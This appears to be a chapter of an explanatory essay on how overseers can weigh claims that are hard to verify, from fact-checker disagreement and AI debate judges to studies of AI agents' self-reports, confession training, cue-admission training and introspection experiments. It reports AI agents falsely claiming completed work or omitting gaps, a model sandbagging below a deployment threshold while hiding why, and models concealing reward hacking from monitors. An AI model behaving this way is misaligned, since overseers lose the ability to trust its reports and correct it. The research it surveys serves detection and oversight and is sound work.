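| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| Snopes could not settle a claim that PolitiFact debunked | 13 |
| The verdicts conflicted | 1 |

One of the 13 cases was a claim that the rapper DMX had received a COVID-19 vaccine days before a heart attack. Snopes rated it "unproven", and three days later PolitiFact rated it false. Both ratings could have been right when published, because "unproven" depends on the evidence available at the time. An overseer should date such verdicts and revisit them.

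Fact-checkers may agree less elsewhere. Lelo's *Assessing the consistency of fact-checking in political debates* found widespread inconsistency among five Brazilian groups that checked the 2022 presidential debates.

Professional training may also add less than one would expect. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), three professional fact-checkers researched 207 news articles, while ordinary Americans read only each article's headline and opening sentence. The average ratings of small, politically balanced groups of these readers matched the professionals' ratings about as closely as the professionals matched one another.

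AI models also have difficulty with the middle of the scale. When Lenz, a fact-checking company, asked five frontier models to rate 1,000 claims submitted by its users, the models did not reach consensus on 63% of those with usable verdicts. On 23%, the two most distant verdicts were at least two steps apart on a five-point scale. Disagreement was concentrated in the intermediate verdicts. An overseer who gives a model a reward of 0 for "unverifiable" and −1 for "false" therefore gives different rewards for labels that checkers don't apply consistently.

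### Debates with a few fact-checks

In a 2026 experiment with debates about fictional worlds, an AI judge that could check a few statements did worse than one that could check none, though it should have done at least as well. The debates used page-length descriptions of three invented continents, so no model could know the answers in advance. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, argued over 106 questions, such as whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened one state's economy relative to a rival's. One copy defended the correct answer and the other a plausible wrong one.

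The debaters could read the description of the world. The judge couldn't, but it could ask a third model whether the description supported a particular statement, and that model was supposed to answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The judge was either another copy of the 70B model or a much smaller 8B model. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

| Checks allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
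|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0% | Not tested |

Most of these figures come from 318 debates, but the test with 20 checks had only 39. If the judge's real error rate were still 5.3%, it would have made no mistakes in 39 debates about 12% of the time. The result is consistent with thorough checking being safe but doesn't prove that it is.

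The transcripts of debates that a judge got right without checks but wrong with them showed two kinds of failure. In about 60% of these debates with the 70B judge, the judge asked about a true or roughly true statement by the honest debater, and the checking model answered that it was false. In about 80% of these debates with the 8B judge, the judge asked about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater. The checking model confirmed it, and the judge wrongly took this as support for the debater's whole argument.

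The first failure came partly from the checking model. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but didn't mention any dispute, so the right answer was "not addressed", but the model answered "no". The same problem could arise outside the experiment, because fact-checking tools that merge "inconclusive" with "refuted" would give a judge the same misleading answer.

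The judge also gave the checking model's answers too much weight. Suppose 95% of the honest debater's statements and 80% of the dishonest debater's are true. A false statement is then four times as likely to come from the dishonest debater. Without any checks, the 70B judge was right 98% of the time, or odds of about 52 to 1. An accurate "no" about one of the honest debater's statements should therefore reduce the odds to about 13 to 1, or a 93% chance that this debater is right. If the checking model wrongly answers "no" to 15% of true statements, the odds should fall only to about 31 to 1. A "yes" about one of the dishonest debater's statements should change the odds even less, because most of both debaters' statements are true.

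Judges became four times as likely to pick the wrong side when they got one check. A single check can reasonably change the verdict in a debate that is closer than average, but judges that weighed the evidence properly would not have erred that much more often. The actual judges appear to have mostly accepted the checking model's answers without scrutiny, much as the weaker judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiments did with criticism. An overseer who gives a judge a few checks should therefore also tell it how often the checks are wrong. The judge should use the checks on statements that would decide the question if false.

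Both judges were old by late-2026 standards, and the smaller one made the second kind of mistake far more often, so stronger judges may make it less. Better judgment alone would help less with the first kind, because a judge that can't see the text has no direct way to notice that a "no" should have been "not addressed".

### AI judges given insufficient evidence

An AI judge also needs to recognize when the available evidence doesn't settle a claim. Pavlíček and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with 300 real claims from fact-checking organizations. Human annotators had gathered evidence on each claim and labeled the claim supported, refuted, conflicting or "not enough information". The AI judges read that evidence mixed with passages about other claims, and could not search for more. In a second test, they read only the passages about other claims, so they would normally have no grounds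 for a verdict.

They also tested a more elaborate procedure called a Tribunal. Two model roles quote passages for or against the claim, and a program confirms that each quotation exists. An auditor then decides what each quotation shows, without seeing how the first two roles interpreted it. If no finding survives, the Tribunal abstains. In the table, a judge "decides" when it gives any verdict other than "not enough information".

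| Judge | Correct, of 300 | Decided | Decisions that were correct | Decided without the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 186 | 203 | 75% | 43 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 156 | 146 | 81% | 21 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 157 | 159 | 76% | Not tested |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 99 | 79 | 72% | Not tested |
| Tribunal, all 9B | 164 | 166 | 78% | 38 |
| Tribunal, 9B with a 27B auditor | 153 | 149 | 79% | 25 |

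The larger Qwen judge was right less often than the smaller one because it answered "not enough information" so often. It gave that answer for 151 claims, but the annotators had given only 38 of them that label. An overseer who took that answer to mean a claim was unverifiable would usually have been wrong by the annotators' standard.

That standard is debatable, though. One claim named two men and gave their prison sentences for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the incident and the sentences but did not name the men. The 9B judge accepted the claim and called the missing names a minor gap. The 27B judge answered that it could not fully verify the claim. Its instructions required evidence for the whole claim, so its answer is a stricter reading rather than a clear mistake. The researchers also developed those instructions using the 9B model and ran every model without extended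 reasoning, so other settings might favor the larger judge.

A second judge from another company would not have revealed the problem. The 27B Qwen judge and the Gemma judge were both wrong on 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them.

Formal rules, rather than the evidence, caused some abstentions. One claim put tourism at 24% of Kenya's economy, while three passages gave figures of about 8% to 11%. The 9B, 27B and Gemma judges all rejected the claim, but every version of the Tribunal abstained. In at least one version, the auditor had agreed that the passages refuted the claim, but a rule blocked the finding because the claim did not state a time period. An overseer who saw only "unverified" would not know that a rule had caused the abstention.

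The order of the passages also affected the 9B judge's verdicts. When the researchers asked it five times with the same passages in different orders, it gave the same verdict every time on only 200 of the 300 claims. The majority verdict was right on 196 claims, ten more than the verdict from a single reading.

Both Qwen judges decided far fewer claims without the evidence, but they still decided 7% to 14% of them. Of the 9B judge's 43 verdicts, 27 matched the annotators' label, as did 17 of the 27B judge's 21, so these were not random guesses. The judges may have recalled some of the facts from training, and some passages about other claims may have been relevant. Even a correct verdict of this kind is a problem for someone who needs to know what the supplied evidence shows, because the evidence doesn't support it.

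The Tribunal's requirement for a genuine quotation did not prevent such verdicts. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. One of the unrelated passages attributed a different story to "a prank website called React 365". The two 9B roles quoted this as evidence against the claim, apparently because it also contained the number 365, and the 9B auditor agreed. The quotation was real, so the Tribunal declared the claim refuted. It abstained when the auditor was the 27B model.

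The 27B model's reluctance helped it when the evidence was missing but hurt it when the evidence was present. But larger models are not always more cautious. Pavlíček and colleagues cite question-answering research in which large models tended to give wrong answers instead of abstaining when the context was insufficient. An overseer therefore can't infer a judge's caution from its size, but can measure it by giving the judge the same claims with and without the decisive evidence.

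## Claims a model makes about its own actions and inner states

The battery agent's claim that it repeated its analysis in an unlogged session is unverifiable only because nobody kept a record. Some claims a model makes about itself would be unverifiable even with a complete record. For example, if the engineer's request had mentioned that the plant manager suspected lithium deposits, the agent might write that this remark did not influence its diagnosis and that it was not trying to please anyone.

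The engineer can check a log to see whether the agent ran an analysis. The log won't show whether the remark influenced the diagnosis, but the engineer could test that by running the agent again without the remark and seeing whether the diagnosis changes. Neither method directly reveals what the agent was trying to do.

### False reports of work

In April 2025, the research organization Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have taken actions it had not, such as running Python code when it had no tool to do so, and defended these claims when users questioned them. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI traced the false claims to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure.

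Later models still make such claims, at least on long and tedious jobs. Smyth and colleagues asked 12 models to review collections of files, for example to find security flaws in a billing service, and to report how they had scoped the review. The prompts did not encourage lying, and every collection was small enough for the models to read in full. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool results. By this lenient test, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. An AI judge compared the report from each of these runs with the list of unread files.

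| Model | Runs with unread files | Claimed a full review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| All 12 models | 774 of 1,140 | 52.8% | 27.5% | 19.6% |

The three GPT-5.6 models came out after OpenAI's fix, yet in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews, they either claimed the review was complete or did not mention the gap. False claims of completeness can hide serious omissions. Agents that wrongly claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers planted, while agents that opened every file missed 32.4%.

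The researchers made these tasks demanding because simpler sets of tasks did not reliably produce the behavior. This may explain why *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) found the behavior rare. That study gave 14 agent configurations small programming jobs, each with a shortcut that looked like a finished solution. Most configurations had no run, out of 12, in which they both took the shortcut and reported the job as done.

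Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites Anthropic's system card as reporting that 4.6% of Fable 5's code summaries were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic also reports that its later Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it has completed a task. The improvement may well be real, but Fable 5's results evidently depend heavily on the test, so a low rate on one kind of work doesn't guarantee a low rate on another.

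### How much a log can settle

Records of real work show a similar pattern. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from conversations between developers and coding agents against the agents' own records. They found that 37.24% of the reports contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support.

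Such claims often come with real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong repository, so the developer's request was unfinished. Everything the developer could easily confirm was true, as with the 12 confirmed claims in the battery report.

Yang and colleagues also built a detector that compares each claim with the records. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The published figures imply that about one claim in five was unfaithful overall, compared with about one in 30 of the claims the detector did not flag. When the researchers simply asked the same underlying model to find unfaithful claims in the same records, it caught 60%. An overseer who has the logs therefore still needs a careful method for reading them.

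Some claims cannot be settled even by reading the records carefully. The researchers had separately collected 395 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. For 56 of these (14%), the records contained too little about the state of the work to identify what had gone wrong. Claims about causes are especially hard to settle from a log. One agent blamed a particular audio component for a program's silence, but it had done nothing to isolate that component from the others.

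Reports of failure deserve more trust than reports of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests how well coding agents build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with records of their work. Nine reports conflicted with the records, and all nine had claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial work or failure conflicted with the records. With only 21 cases, the true rate of false admissions could be as high as about 13%, but the difference makes sense if training rewards the appearance of success.

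Results from Smyth and colleagues show that an agent's claim to have completed a task can be weak evidence that it did. Agents opened every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed a full review in 409 others. If the agents also claimed a full review in all 366 complete runs, only 47% of such claims were true. Reading the claim would then raise an overseer's estimate that the agent had opened every file from 32% to 47%.

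### Rewarding a confession only for honesty

If training rewards a model for looking successful, admitting a fault in its answer may lower its reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to avoid this. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a second output, called a confession, that lists the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats on a test keeps any reward it gained by cheating and earns more by admitting it.

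OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases. That figure depends on how often the model misbehaved as well as on how honestly it confessed. The same 4.4% would mean that it failed to confess about 9% of the time when it misbehaved if it misbehaved in half of cases, but 44% of the time if it misbehaved in only 10% of cases.

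The obvious objection is that the model could deceive the confession's grader as easily as the answer's. The grader has no answer key, since a developer who knew about every fault could penalize the faults directly. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) reply that the grader doesn't have to be impossible to fool. Honesty only has to be the easiest way to earn the reward. Let *h* be the chance that the grader accepts an honest confession and *f* the chance that it accepts a false denial. Honesty earns more on average whenever

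*h* > *f*.

On a hard programming task, a model might have a 10% chance of passing the tests honestly and a 50% chance of passing by cheating, so cheating earns more reward on average. Even if a false denial would fool the confession's grader 50% of the time, the model can do better by confessing, because it can point to the exact line where it cheated and the grader can easily verify that.

OpenAI tested this argument by training the model against a deliberately weak judge that was bad at counting. The task was to write sentences of specified lengths, and the model learned to fool the judge by putting a false word count after each sentence. The same judge scored the confessions. As training went on, the judge missed more of the faulty answers, but the model came to admit nearly all of them. The researchers could check this because a stronger evaluator assessed the answers independently.

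In their other tests, Barak and colleagues checked the confessions by giving a separate judge a description of one kind of misbehavior and asking whether the model had confessed to it. The test is sensible, but it covers only faults that somebody thought to define. The researchers acknowledge that a model might confess honestly when asked about a fault and still not reveal one that nobody asked about.

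According to OpenAI, most failures to confess came from confusion, for example when the model didn't realize that it had made a mistake. A later training run produced an exception on a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly. The model read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. After confession training, it seemed to confess less fully on this test. In most of the failures, it admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly say that it had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline, but they are still a good example of a model reporting its action while leaving out the reason.

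The condition *h* > *f* also explains why it is harder to train a model to be honest about its reasons than about its actions. A model that admits cheating on a test can point to the code, but a model that admits to a motive may have no evidence to show. The grader then has no good way to tell that the admission is honest and that a denial would be false. In that case, training can teach honesty about motives only if the habit carries over from faults that a grader can confirm.

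It is also unclear how much of the improvement was in honesty. After training, the model was more likely to state that it had broken an instruction and less likely to write that it was unsure. More thorough self-review would produce the same change. To distinguish honesty from thoroughness, researchers would need a test in which the model lied in its confession before this training.

Other methods teach confession by example, which can have side effects. Chaurasia, Tan and Li report that the self-report training from *Spilling the Beans*, in which half of the example answers are lies, leads models to make more factual mistakes on similar questions.

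### Admitting what influenced an answer

Overseers need an experiment, not a log, to check a claim such as "that hint did not influence me." In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) gave a model exam questions containing a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored answer A. They then moved the cue to a different wrong answer. If the model chose the cued answer both times, the cue had influenced it, regardless of its written reasoning.

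The researchers, two of them at the AI company Scale, used this test to evaluate *verbalization fine-tuning*. They first found questions on which a cue had changed the model's answer without the model mentioning it. They had another model edit the reasoning to acknowledge the cue, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the edited versions. Next, they used reinforcement learning that deliberately rewarded the cued wrong answers, to imitate a flawed reward. Two comparison models went through the same reinforcement learning, one with no preparation and the other after being trained to ignore cues. The table covers only kinds of cue that were not used in training before the reinforcement learning.

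| Preparation | Admitted the influence, before reinforcement learning | Admitted it, afterwards | Undetected influence, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| Learning to ignore cues | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| Learning to admit cues | 43% | 94% | 6% |

The last column is the share of all answers that followed the cue without admitting it. All three models learned to follow the cue almost every time, so their results in this column differ mainly because of how often they admitted it. One model had first learned to ignore cues, but the flawed reward undid that, and by then the model had almost stopped mentioning them. Siegel and Turpin describe the method's goal as transparent rather than perfect behavior.

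A model can also learn to admit influences that did not exist. Before reinforcement learning, the trained model correctly avoided mentioning 97% of the cues that had not affected its answer, so an admission was strong evidence of influence, multiplying the odds of a real one by about 14. Later, the model mentioned cues almost every time, and the average of its accuracy on real and absent influences fell to 57%, where 50% is chance. If it was admitting 94% of real influences by then, it was also claiming about 80% of absent ones, and an admission multiplied the odds of a real influence by only about 1.2.

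Turpin and colleagues note that by the end of training the cue always mattered, so the best policy was to admit everything. More realistic training might not produce the same result. The model was also small, and the new cues were fairly similar to those it had trained on.

The engineer could use the same kind of experiment on the battery agent by running it several times with and without the manager's remark. The company can't test the claim about last winter's charging this way, because it can't rerun the winter.

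### Whether models can observe their own states

An honest model can report its inner states only if it has access to them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), at Anthropic, tested whether a model has such access by creating internal states whose content was already known. Lindsey recorded a Claude model's internal activity while it read text in capital letters and subtracted its activity on a control text. Lindsey then added the resulting pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, a method called *concept injection*, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about.

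In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an unexpected pattern related to loudness or shouting before the pattern had affected its writing, so it could not have inferred this from its own output. With the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and writes that "failures of introspection remain the norm". The models also added details about their supposed experiences that nobody could verify, such as calling the thought unnaturally intense.

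If a model detects only 20% of injected thoughts, its denial is almost no evidence that a thought was absent. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a follow-up, the prompt tells the model that half of the trials contain an injected thought. Suppose the model detects 20% of these thoughts and wrongly reports a thought in 1% of the other trials. If it reports a thought, the chance that there was one rises from 50% to 95%. If it reports nothing, the chance falls only to 45%. A sincere "I was not trying to deceive you" may be similarly weak evidence if the model usually fails to notice its own attempts to deceive.

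In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation where it made no sense, then asked the model about it. The model normally called the word an accident. But when Lindsey had also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier internal activity, the model accepted the word as intentional. This is good evidence that the model's claims about intention depend partly on its internal activity. It also means the model claimed an intention that Lindsey had planted.

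The models in these experiments are old by late-2026 standards, and the most capable ones generally did best, so newer models may do better. Injecting a thought is also an unnatural intervention, and Lindsey cautions that it is unclear how the results apply to ordinary use.

### Translating internal activity into text

An overseer could read a model's internal activity instead of asking the model. That activity is a long list of numbers, so researchers have built tools that turn it into sentences. According to Anthropic, one such method from December 2025, Activation Oracles, trains language models to answer questions about their own activity in ordinary language. A later Anthropic project, Natural Language Autoencoders, aims to turn Claude's "thoughts" into text. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team said that it already runs monitors based on such tools in production, but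 that the tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

The translation calls for caution partly because it is itself a claim by a language model. If the tool outputs "the model is hiding the real cause of the failures", the engineer has another claim that is no easier to verify. The translator could misread the activity or add plausible details, as Claude did when describing injected thoughts.

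Training doesn't remove this problem. Researchers can train a translator of a model's internal activity on questions with known answers, such as which text the model has just read, but they have no answer key for the model's intentions. An autoencoder needs no answer key because it learns by compressing its input and rebuilding it from the compressed version. If the compressed version is text, an accurate reconstruction shows that the text as a whole carries information about the activity, but individual sentences could still be false.

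A translator is still useful as a separate source of evidence, because nobody has rewarded it for making the model's work look good. Researchers can also measure its error rates by injecting known concepts and checking whether it names them. Even with low error rates, most of the reports it flags can be honest if deception is rare. Suppose 1% of reports are deceptive, and a translator flags 90% of those and 5% of the honest ones. Only about 15% of the flagged reports would then be deceptive. An overseer could reasonably use such a flag to decide which reports to investigate, but not to conclude that a model was deceptive.

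### Applying the options to self-reports

Discounting works best here if the overseer treats admissions and denials separately, giving much more weight to "I did not finish" than to "I finished". Admissions can lose this advantage if training rewards them too freely, as the model that admitted nearly every cue shows.

Asking a model to abstain does more harm when the claim is about its actions than when it is about its inner states. If the agent can't tell whether the manager's remark influenced it, "I don't know" is the right answer, and the engineer loses little by not hearing a denial. But if the agent doesn't mention that it left files unread, a reader may assume it read them all, which is why Smyth and colleagues counted such omissions as misleading.

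An overseer can use logs to build a track record for a model's claims about its actions, and repeated runs to do the same for its claims about what influenced it. Neither record reliably shows whether the model's claims about its motives are true. The model in the sandbagging test would have earned a good record for admitting wrong answers, but the overseer still would not have learned why it gave them.

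Penalties carry the greatest risk, because they can teach a model to stop reporting its faults. Suppose the battery agent never repeated its analysis. Admitting this costs it *L* points. If it lies, the overseer finds out with probability *d* and subtracts *L* plus an extra *E* for lying. Admitting the fault is cheaper only if

*E* > *L*(1 − *d*)/*d*.

If the overseer catches 10% of such lies, the extra penalty for lying must be more than nine times the penalty for the fault. If the session was unlogged and left no trace, the overseer has no chance of catching the lie, and no penalty is large enough to deter it. Smyth and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that ordinary training may already create this problem if graders prefer reports that claim to be complete over reports that admit a gap.

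Confession training removes the penalty for admitting a fault, so the developer can't use confessions to lower the reward for the model's answers without again giving it a reason to hide its faults. OpenAI therefore presents confessions as a way to reveal misbehavior, not to prevent it. Turpin and colleagues similarly warn about penalizing a model for what a monitor finds in its written reasoning, since earlier research found that enough of this pressure teaches models to conceal their cheating. They suggest using the admissions to find and fix flaws in the reward before training again, or to reject individual answers once the model is in use.
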